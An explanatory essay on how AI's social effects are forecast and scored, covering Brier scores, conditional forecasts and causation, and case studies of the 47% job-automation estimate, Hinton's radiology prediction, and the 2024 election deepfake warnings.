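# Forecasts of AI's effects on society and their use in safety work and public debate

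## What it means to forecast AI's effects on society

A forecast of AI's effects on society is a prediction about people and institutions, such as how many clerks will lose their jobs because firms use AI, whether faked recordings will shift an election, or whether more people will become able to make a dangerous virus. Economists, AI researchers, security analysts and AI companies publish such forecasts, and governments, charities and laboratories write rules and spend money partly based on them. A social effect differs from a capability, which is what an AI system can do. A good deal has to happen between a program being able to draft a sound contract, which is a capability, and law firms hiring fewer junior lawyers as a result, which is a social effect.

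### From capability to effect

Every such forecast must account for four steps. First, an AI system must be able to do the task well enough and cheaply enough. Second, people must adopt it, which means relying on it for real work and not just trying it out. Third, their use must change something that matters, such as the number of people on a payroll. Fourth, society responds. For example, unions bargain, regulators intervene, workers retrain, and customers ask for a human being. These responses alter the earlier steps, so the eventual effect in the statistics depends partly on how people reacted when it began.

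In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the path into three stages: a capability first exists, it is deployed in widely used products, and society begins to change measurably. The research organisation RAND published their review in April. Language models drafted most of the prose, and the researchers checked it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. The length of the gap between a capability and its effects is also uncertain. American factories took up electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the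 sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

An invented example shows how the uncertainty grows. Suppose 100,000 people in a country answer customers' calls for a living, and a forecaster wants to know how many of those jobs AI will remove in five years. The forecaster estimates that AI will be able to handle between 40% and 80% of the calls, and that firms will hand over between 25% and 75% of those. For every 10% of calls that AI takes, staff numbers are expected to fall by only 4% to 8%, because shorter queues bring in more calls and the calls left to staff take longer. Between half and all of those cuts are expected to remain after society responds, for example with a law giving callers the right to a human. The low estimate is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2% of the jobs, or 2,000, and the high estimate is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 = 48%, or 48,000. The high estimate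 is 24 times the low one, even though none of the four inputs varies by more than a factor of three.

That is somewhat unfair to the forecaster, since all four links would have to fall at the same end of their ranges. If the links varied independently and each range covered 90% of the plausible cases, the combined 90% range would run from roughly 4,300 to 22,000 jobs. But the links affect one another. Firms adopt a better system more extensively, which widens the range, and deeper cuts provoke a stronger response, which narrows it. Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper on predicting what AI will do to work, adds that causation also runs from employment to adoption, since a shortage of workers can push a firm to buy AI. Firms also deploy AI first where they expect the best returns, so early adopters' results are a poor guide to everyone else's.

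### How people make the forecasts

In an expert survey, researchers ask many specialists for a date or a probability, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor." Part of that 69-year gap may reflect a real belief that deployment takes a long time, and part surely comes from the phrasing, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

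The organisers of a forecasting tournament ask everyone the same questions about what will happen by a set date, then score the answers once the outcomes are known. Standing expert panels combine tournaments with surveys by questioning the same people repeatedly. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Markets react quickly to news but work badly for questions that won't be settled for decades, because few people want to tie up their money for that long.

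Other forecasters extrapolate from data, measuring something for several years and extending the line. The evaluation group METR, for instance, found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This method assumes that the future resembles the past, so it can't predict a break in the trend. Economists build models in which production is a set of tasks that firms divide between workers and machines. These models can account for job losses, higher productivity and new tasks. Many of these studies start from an occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or help with. Lee stresses that exposure measures potential rather than actual use. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* describe one possible course of events in detail, sometimes with a probability attached.

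Most of this effort goes into the first link. Sarma and colleagues find that most methods for forecasting AGI mainly predict when a capability will appear, and that few aim directly at deployment or social change. They rate forecasts of economic impact as among the least robust signals, and say that nobody has a model with validated parameters for predicting a capability's effects on society. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists such models among the work still to do. In the call-centre example, learning for certain that AI would be able to handle 60% of the calls would only halve the forecaster's spread, leaving extremes of 3,000 and 36,000 jobs, a factor of twelve.

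### Checking a forecast

A forecast that nobody can check is only an opinion, even if it includes a number. Checking a forecast requires resolution, which means settling the question against what happened, using rules that the organisers fix beforehand. "Will AI cause mass unemployment by 2030?" has no such rules. "Will the official unemployment rate for December 2030 exceed 8%?" does, but it doesn't mention AI, and a recession could push the rate above 8% whether or not AI had any effect. Forecasts of social effects constantly face this trade-off, since the more cleanly a question resolves, the less its answer tends to show about what caused the outcome.

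Once questions resolve, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, averaged over the questions, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions about the coming year, and we compare the answers with a baseline forecast, a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat. Here the rule is to assume that things carry on much as before.

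| Question | Forecaster | Outcome | Squared gap | Baseline | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment passes 6% | 0.20 | No (0) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Over 30% of firms use AI | 0.70 | Yes (1) | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Parliament restricts AI in hiring | 0.60 | No (0) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.163 | | 0.060 |

Somebody who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so the forecaster did better than a shrug. The baseline did much better still. One overconfident answer about parliament did most of the damage, which is how squaring works, and with only three questions it may have been bad luck. A serious comparison needs dozens or hundreds. The score also rewards honesty. A person who really believes in a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by rounding it up to certainty. (Some researchers, including the team behind *Human and Algorithmic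 Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question.)

Calibration is a narrower test. It checks whether, for example, about 70% of the things a forecaster called 70% likely happened. A forecaster can pass this test and still be of little use. Suppose 30 out of 100 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 60% on 40 questions, of which 24 come true, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 come true. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better score, 0.15, because the forecasts distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

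Much of this practice goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in the 1980s began collecting predictions from political and economic experts and checking them against what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did barely better than random guessing, according to Harford's summary in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from all over the world and won. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the win to training against common biases, teams and markets that rewarded careful thinking, better ways of combining answers, and putting the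 best performers, known as "superforecasters", together in elite teams.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters' scores stayed high two years in a row. The top scorers in any large crowd are partly lucky, but if these scores had been due to luck alone, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as saying that teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, which seems to mean that their Brier scores were lower by that much.

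Some people are measurably better than others at forecasting world events, but it is less clear whether this skill carries over to AI. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether superforecasters' or AI researchers' views of AGI should count for more. There is also no track record to consult, since AGI has not arrived.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

A minister deciding on a policy wants to know what the policy would change. Knowing only that some disaster has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help much with that. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which predict one thing on the assumption that another happens. For example, forecasters might put the risk of a serious AI accident at 14% in countries that adopt policy X and at 26% in countries that don't. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that X cuts the risk nearly in half.

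Countries that adopt a policy X can have a lower accident risk than those that don't, even if X has no effect. Suppose there are 100 countries, half with strong regulators and a 10% risk of an accident, and half with weak regulators and a 30% risk. X doesn't change these risks, but strong regulators like it, so 40 of the 50 countries with strong regulators adopt it and only 10 of the 50 with weak regulators do. Among adopters, we would expect 4 accidents in countries with strong regulators and 3 in countries with weak ones, or 7 in 50 (14%). Among the rest, we would expect 1 and 12, or 13 in 50 (26%). Forecasts of 14% for adopters and 26% for the rest would therefore be exactly right. If X instead raised every adopter's risk by two percentage points, adopters would still look safer, at 16% against 26%.

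The same problem arises when the question is about a single decision. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, discusses a play-money market in which traders put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and at 5.4% if it didn't. The traders may have expected the zone to start a fight, and dynomight thought this the more likely explanation. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might do other dangerous things. Causation can also run in the other direction. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, emissions will tend to be higher in the futures where the treaty passes, even if the treaty is useless. Conditional forecasts like these estimate what statisticians write as P(A|B),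 the chance of A when one observes B, but someone deciding whether to do B needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A when somebody brings B about.

People disagree about how bad this is in practice. The economist Robin Hanson proposed letting conditional markets guide decisions, an idea called futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dynomight objects with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being always heads and is otherwise always tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. A sensible trader pays more for B, the worse coin, because if others discover that it is always tails, its price will drop and the trader will get a refund. When somebody ran the experiment, people did bid B well above A. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result but replies that the bias arises only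 when traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He argues that the problem mostly goes away if insiders can trade and the exact time of the decision is announced in advance. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, so that traders sometimes bet on a decision that carries no hidden information.

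Hanson's remedies seem workable for a company that runs its own market and chooses when to make decisions. They suit a parliament voting on AI rules much less well, since it votes in response to events and is unlikely to decide at random. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) gives formal conditions under which the difference between two predictions equals the effect of an action, but a forecaster has to argue that those conditions hold. Checking directly would require running history twice, which *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does in a simulated world, with and without a change such as a new form of government. In one pilot, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 forecast much worse when the change was real, while a condition that changed nothing left its score about the same.

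### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can be self-defeating if people act on it and prevent what it predicted. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a large AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals. The hospitals then spend heavily on defence, the true risk falls to 10%, and no attack comes. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.01 of a rival who said 10% out of complacency. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the first forecast was a useful warning or a false alarm.

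The forecaster could have said "60% if the hospitals do nothing". That would have been a better statement, but it can't be scored because the hospitals acted. The forecaster could also allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose the risk is 60% when nobody publishes a warning and falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the published figure. Then publishing 60% produces a risk of 30%, publishing 20% produces a risk of 50%, and only a published figure of 40% matches the resulting risk. Finding that figure requires a forecast of how people will respond, which is the last and least studied link in the chain. A grader can also look at hospitals that ignored the warning, or at attacks the new defences stopped, though neither gives a definitive answer.

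Self-fulfilling forecasts come true because people act on them. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips became a target for the whole industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). They think optimistic AGI forecasts could likewise attract money and talent that make AGI arrive sooner. A market price can also become a signal that people organise around. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines three political shocks of 2024 for this effect and finds that only one, the assassination attempt, met the conditions for a strong effect. Publishing a forecast doesn't automatically change events, so anyone who credits or blames a forecast for an outcome has to show who acted on it.

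### When a forecast matters to a decision

A forecast can be judged by its accuracy and, separately, by whether a different forecast would have led to a different decision. Suppose a laboratory can spend $2 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of an accident costing $100 million. If the probability of an accident is p, the safeguard saves 0.5 × p × $100 million on average, so it is worth buying whenever p is above 4%. If one expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 40%, one of them will end up with a much worse Brier score, but the laboratory should buy the safeguard either way. If their estimates were 3% and 6%, the decision would depend on which expert was right. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard would halve the risk, which is a causal claim of the kind that conditional forecasts can get wrong.

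A forecast that fails this test may still have been worth making. Harford argues that much of the value lies in the process, because a good scenario exercise makes experts and decision makers think through a hard problem together. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it doesn't justify acting on the resulting number.

Some policies depend on forecasts more than others. Sarma and colleagues would have governments fund research and train talent whatever the expected date of AGI, so a more accurate date would change little there. They want security measures to follow demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They think help for displaced workers can wait until the displacement shows up in the data. But they add that retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and set up, so a government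 would have to start building them on the basis of a forecast to have them ready when workers need them.

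## The job-loss predictions of 2013 and 2016

Governments began planning for workers displaced by AI well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and many of their documents cited an estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation". The estimate came from *The Future of Employment*, a September 2013 paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted that AI would soon read medical scans better than radiologists do, and advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Enough time has passed to compare both predictions with what happened.

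### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

They used O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it demands. Their data covered 702 occupations, which made up 97% of American jobs. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. Cashiers, dishwashers and loan officers got a 1, while nurses, clergy and fashion designers got a 0.

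A statistical model then extended these labels to the remaining occupations, using nine O\*NET ratings of things that Frey and Osborne thought machines did badly, such as originality, persuasion, caring for others and manual dexterity. The dexterity scale runs from screwing in a light bulb to open-heart surgery. The model, a Gaussian process classifier, gives each occupation a hidden score, f, so that occupations with similar ratings get similar scores. It converts the score into a probability of automation with the formula 1/(1 + e^−f), so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 2 becomes 88%. The results could differ from the labels used to train the model. Waiters had been labelled safe, but the model gave them a 94% probability of automation.

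Frey and Osborne added up the employment in every occupation that scored above 70%, which came to 47% of the total. Occupations scoring between 30% and 70% made up another 19%, and those scoring below 30% made up 33%. Telemarketers scored 99%, accountants 94% and physicians 0.4%. The 47% was therefore the share of workers in occupations above a cut-off, not the expected share of jobs lost.

To check the model, they trained it on half of the 70 labels, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given a random occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. That is a good result, but it only shows that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings. Nobody had tested the labels against actual automation, and choosing clear-cut occupations made the labels easier to predict.

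The estimate covers only the first step on the path from capability to effect. Frey and Osborne acknowledged this. They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They gave the period as an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". But they also wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, and that most transport and office workers were likely to be replaced in a first wave. Newspapers understandably read this as a forecast. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that the study "wasn't even a prediction", though Frey later described it to the New Statesman as "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The study gave neither a date nor a count of jobs, so no outcome could have shown it to be right or wrong.

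Some of the judgements about capability have held up better than others. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades, and their model put the probability of automation at 3.8% for writers, 4.2% for software developers and 8.2% for graphic designers. Large language models now draft prose and write software, while much of the manual work that scored far higher still needs people.

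### Why the same labels also gave 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) put the American figure at 9% in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They had no new information about what machines could do and started from Frey and Osborne's scores, but they changed the unit of analysis from the occupation to the individual worker.

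They used an international survey that asked workers what tasks they did. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so they first assigned each American worker the scores of all the occupations in that worker's group. Next they estimated how those scores varied with the worker's tasks, education, income, sex and firm size. They then gave more weight to the scores that best fitted each worker, and repeated the procedure until the weights stabilized. This produced a predicted score for each worker, and only 9% of Americans scored above 70%. In the other countries, the same formula put the share of workers above 70% at between 6% (Korea) and 12% (Austria).

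Much of the drop from 47% to 9% came from differences between people with the same job title. Frey and Osborne's model had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% risk, but only 24% of them worked without group work or face-to-face contact. It had given retail salespeople a 92% risk, but only 4% of them worked without either. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) isolated this effect and found that it lowered the American figure from 38% to 9%. The rest of the drop, from 47% to 38%, presumably reflects other differences, such as the broader occupational groups.

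The 70% cut-off exaggerates the disagreement, because the share of workers above it can fall sharply while the average risk stays the same. Suppose there are 100 clerks and 100 carers. If they are scored by occupation, the clerks get 90% and the carers 10%, so half of the workers are at high risk. If they are scored individually, the 20 clerks who work alone get 85%, the 80 who deal with customers get 60%, and the carers, who do a fair amount of paperwork, get 35%. The average risk is 50% either way, but the share at high risk falls from 50% to 10%.

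Something like this seems to have happened in the OECD's next estimate. In *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Nedelkoska and Quintini used the same expert labels with finer occupational groups and found that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk. The OECD's Hyee gives the study's figure for the United States as 10%. But the median job in the study had a 48% chance of being automatable, as Osborne and Frey pointed out.

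Osborne and Frey also objected to including sex and education in the 2016 formula, because it implied that a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is safer from self-driving cars than a male taxi driver without one. Nedelkoska and Quintini left such variables out. Osborne and Frey also doubted that truck drivers' tasks differ enough from driver to driver to matter, and argued that firms simplify work to suit a new machine. Farm labourers' tasks in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farm labourers in rich countries eventually worked with tractors.

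I'm persuaded by the tractor argument that talking with customers doesn't always protect a job, since a firm can redesign the job to remove the conversation.

But firms have to find that redesign worthwhile, which again is a question about adoption, and neither side had data on it. The 9% and 47% estimates rest on the same 70 labels and differ mostly in how they spread those labels over the workforce.

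### What happened to the high-risk jobs

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) followed 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using the OECD's task-based measure of risk. Total employment grew in every country. Within countries, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. The OECD adds in its policy brief on the study that employment grew faster in the countries with the highest risk in 2012 than in the others.

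The ranking of occupations therefore had some predictive value, although mass unemployment did not occur. According to Marrison's summary of the study, prospects worsened for clerical support workers, skilled agricultural workers, and metal and machinery workers. Less educated workers became more concentrated in high-risk occupations, but their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups, largely because the number of less educated workers had fallen.

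It is less clear that the ranking beat a baseline forecast. Economists had shown by 2003 that jobs made up of routine tasks had been disappearing since 1980, and anyone who extended that trend would also have expected clerks to do worse than nurses. Automation also may not have caused the slower growth, since trade and changing demand affect the same occupations. The data stop in 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT.

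### Hinton and the radiologists

Frey and Osborne's model had placed physicians among the workers safest from automation. But at a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

He reasoned that a neural network learns from examples and can be trained on far more scans than any doctor will see in a lifetime. Recent progress supported him. On a well-known test of recognising objects in photographs, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

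Even the ten-year deadline has now passed, and radiologists are in short supply. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015. *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton spoke.

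Hospitals use AI in radiology, but it hasn't replaced radiologists. American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology AI programs by 2025, and radiologists use them to measure organs, sharpen images and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Most programs look for only one or a few conditions, and many perform worse on scans from hospitals other than those that supplied their training data. Insurers and regulators are wary of diagnosis without a doctor. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as advising colleagues and talking to patients, and the number of scans keeps rising.

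Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to read most scans together. That is a reasonable correction to his forecast of what AI could do, but his advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would need fewer of them. The advice was also risky. An American radiologist needs about five years of training after medical school, so a country that stopped training them in 2016 would have felt the shortage from about 2021 and needed years to reverse it. If it had kept training them and Hinton had been right, some expensive specialists would have needed other work.

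### What governments did with the numbers

The 47% figure spread quickly. In 2015 the Bank of England's chief economist used Frey and Osborne's method to estimate that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk, and a BBC web page showing readers the risk to their own occupation drew 1.3 million views on its first day. Both examples come from *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, which the University of Oxford wrote for a national assessment of research. The university had good reason to list the strongest cases of influence it could find, and most of them are citations in reports. Germany's labour ministry had the study adapted to German workers and published a white paper in 2016 that stressed retraining. In Britain, the Taylor Review of working practices cited the figure in 2017, but the government's resulting Good Work Plan dealt mainly with employment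 rights, such as those of agency workers.

The White House made the most detailed use of the estimates. In December 2016, the Executive Office of the President cited estimates that 9% to 47% of jobs were threatened over the next decade or two, without favoring either end of the range. It noted for context that about 6% of American jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, while slightly more appear. Losing 47% of jobs evenly over twenty years would add about 0.6 percentage points to that quarterly loss, or about 1.2 points if it took ten years. The comparison is a little too comforting, because a waiter whose restaurant closes can look for work at another, but a driver replaced by software may find that nobody is hiring drivers. The White House economists made a similar point about losses concentrated in a few occupations.

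They also made their own estimate, that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs. It improved on the 47% estimate in one respect, by allowing for the parts of each job other than driving. They counted 80% to 100% of heavy-truck drivers as threatened but only 30% to 40% of school-bus drivers, who also have to look after children. They warned that the change might take years or decades.

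They also described another figure inconsistently. They wrote that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, but they labeled the 83% on their own chart as the median probability of automation in those occupations, not a share of jobs. Slides published by the National Academies label it the same way.

Among other policies, the economists recommended more training, at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefit in every state, and wage insurance to replace up to half the lost pay of displaced workers who took lower-paid jobs. President Obama had already proposed the benefit changes and the wage insurance in January 2016, and the economists wrote that most of their strategies would matter with or without AI. The forecast gave another reason for these policies, but only one proposal seems to have depended on it. The economists wrote that unemployment insurance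 might need a significant upgrade if job losses approached Frey and Osborne's estimate. Making the upgrade conditional was a sensible way to use such an uncertain number, although they didn't specify what level of losses should trigger it or prepare legislation for it.

The administration left office a month later. Steven Mnuchin, the next Treasury Secretary, dismissed the issue in 2017, GeekWire reported the following year. Congress enacted neither the 26-week minimum nor the general wage insurance. It greatly expanded unemployment benefits in March 2020, but in response to the pandemic.

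## The warnings about AI and the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held elections in 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared. Many officials and researchers expected a flood of deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos, recordings or images of things that never happened. Unlike Frey and Osborne's 47% figure, which had no firm date, these warnings concerned a particular year, so parts of them can be compared with what happened.

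### The predictions

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. The Forum's summary, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), warned that they "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and could lead to civil unrest. The ranking came from a survey in which 1,490 experts rated how severe each risk would be, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks*. The experts were not rating how likely each risk was, and their ratings covered all misinformation, including misinformation made without AI.

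Others used stronger language. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb". In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay collect similar statements, including a prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They also cite a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

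Most of these statements could not turn out to be wrong, because "may radically disrupt" is compatible with any outcome and expressing concern is not the same as making a prediction. But evidence could count against the warnings' claims that AI fakes would make up much of the misinformation in circulation, deceive voters in ways older tricks could not, and change election results. Nobody set a threshold for any of these claims beforehand. One clear test would have been whether AI content exceeded 10% of the election misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers identified in 2024.

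Some researchers had predicted the opposite. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but no easier to distribute, as they recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Mass persuasion also rarely sways voters much, which gave forecasters a good baseline. Simon and Altay describe an experiment in which exposing 1.7 million voters to an average of 754 political ads each over eight months had minimal effects. People had also given similar warnings about deepfakes before the 2020 US election, and the harm had not followed.

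### What researchers counted

After the elections, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that *WIRED* magazine had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For instance, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out messages he had typed. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation about the US election.

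Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own prediction and classified the cases themselves, and the list contained only what journalists had noticed. Their cost comparison also doesn't account for how many different fakes someone wants to make. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the New Orleans magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. If a voice actor had charged $300, AI would have made the recording 300 times cheaper. That saving would matter a great deal to someone who wanted 10,000 different recordings, which would cost $10,000 instead of $3 million, but much less to someone who needs one fake that spreads.

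A team at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, monitored elections as they happened. By May 2024 it had found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were due in 2024, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. The team then identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined, as EUROPARABCT reports. It found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes in the US campaign, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told the British parliament in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Stockwell's explanation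 was that there had been too little AI content and that the people who consumed it often already agreed with it.

The Institute's researchers also asked whether candidates had lost elections they were expected to win. This comparison can reveal an upset but not a small shift, since polls often miss by two or three points. An upset is also weak evidence that AI changed the result. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party unexpectedly lost, and nobody knows how much the recording contributed.

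Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners identified during the year's major elections, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024). Meta had an obvious interest in reporting a low figure, and the figure excludes fakes that nobody recognised as AI. But a very large number of AI fakes should have been visible in at least one of these counts.

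The warnings may have done some harm themselves. During the British campaign, people accused a real candidate of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI for creating conditions in which such theories thrive. To that extent the forecast was self-fulfilling, because people who had heard that AI would make it impossible to know what was real began to doubt real things. AI also caused harm that had little to do with persuasion. Stockwell reports that people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, and worries that this will discourage women from standing for office.

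### What the warnings set in motion

On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference. The number of signatories later rose to 27. They promised eight steps, such as developing ways to label AI content, looking for deceptive fakes on their platforms and telling the public what they were doing. The accord was voluntary and ran only "through 2024". It covered convincing audio, video and images (but not text) that faked candidates or election officials, or that misled people about how to vote.

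Several US states also passed laws on political deepfakes, but most only require political actors to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Late in the US campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering questions about the election. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million, but rules against such calls had existed for years.

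It is hard to find out what the accord achieved. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compares the companies' promises with their own accounts of what they had done, taken from the accord's website and their statements to a US senator and the Center. Only 12 of the 27 companies answered the Center. On average, the companies' accounts covered about two-thirds of the commitments, often vaguely, and the Center had no way to verify the accounts.

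### Did the safeguards prevent the harm?

Meta said that its existing policies had "proved sufficient". If safeguards like these prevented a flood of deepfakes, then the warnings were self-defeating and helped keep the year quiet. In a review for the Munich Security Conference (2024), Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler suggest that AI disinformation had so little effect partly because of the safeguards and because campaigns feared for their reputations. But they also point out that most voters hold firm preferences, which would mean the forecast was wrong, and that AI fakes were not yet good enough to replace ordinary ones, which would mean it was premature.

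A low count of deepfakes fits all of these explanations. Finding out whether the safeguards kept the count low requires cases where the explanations imply different results.

| Evidence | If safeguards prevented the harm | If little harm was coming anyway | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections before the accord | More harm than in later ones | Little harm in either | No clear sign that AI decided any of them |
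| Attempts that platforms caught | Many | Few | Meta reported low volumes |
| Companies that did more | Less harm on their services | No difference | Companies' reports are too vague to compare |
| Platforms drop their safeguards | Harm rises | Little change | Some cut back after 2024, but AI also improved |

The first comparison, with elections held before the companies signed the accord, is the most useful. Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia all voted in January or February 2024. A China-based operation circulated deepfake videos in Taiwan, but they were soon exposed. In Pakistan and Indonesia, campaigns used AI heavily but mostly without trying to deceive anyone. The comparison is only useful for judging measures that began with the accord, because warnings had been circulating since 2023 and may already have made journalists and officials more alert.

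Meta's figure gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards would have had to stop. If AI fakes were 1% of the misinformation, there was 1 for every 99 items of other kinds. If safeguards had stopped nine out of ten AI fakes, there would have been 10 for every 99 without them, or about 9% of the total. For AI fakes to have made up half of the misinformation without safeguards, the safeguards must have stopped about 99% of them. Voluntary measures that many companies could barely document are unlikely to have been that effective.

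The Biden calls are the best evidence on the other side. Somebody showed that a convincing fake of the president could be made for a dollar, the authorities imposed a large fine, and nobody tried it again on that scale. Fear of punishment may well have deterred imitators, and counts of fakes can't include the ones people were afraid to make. But imitators may also have concluded that the calls did not work. The large number of fakes made without AI doesn't show whether safeguards worked, since people would make them if safeguards blocked their AI tools and also if they had never needed AI.

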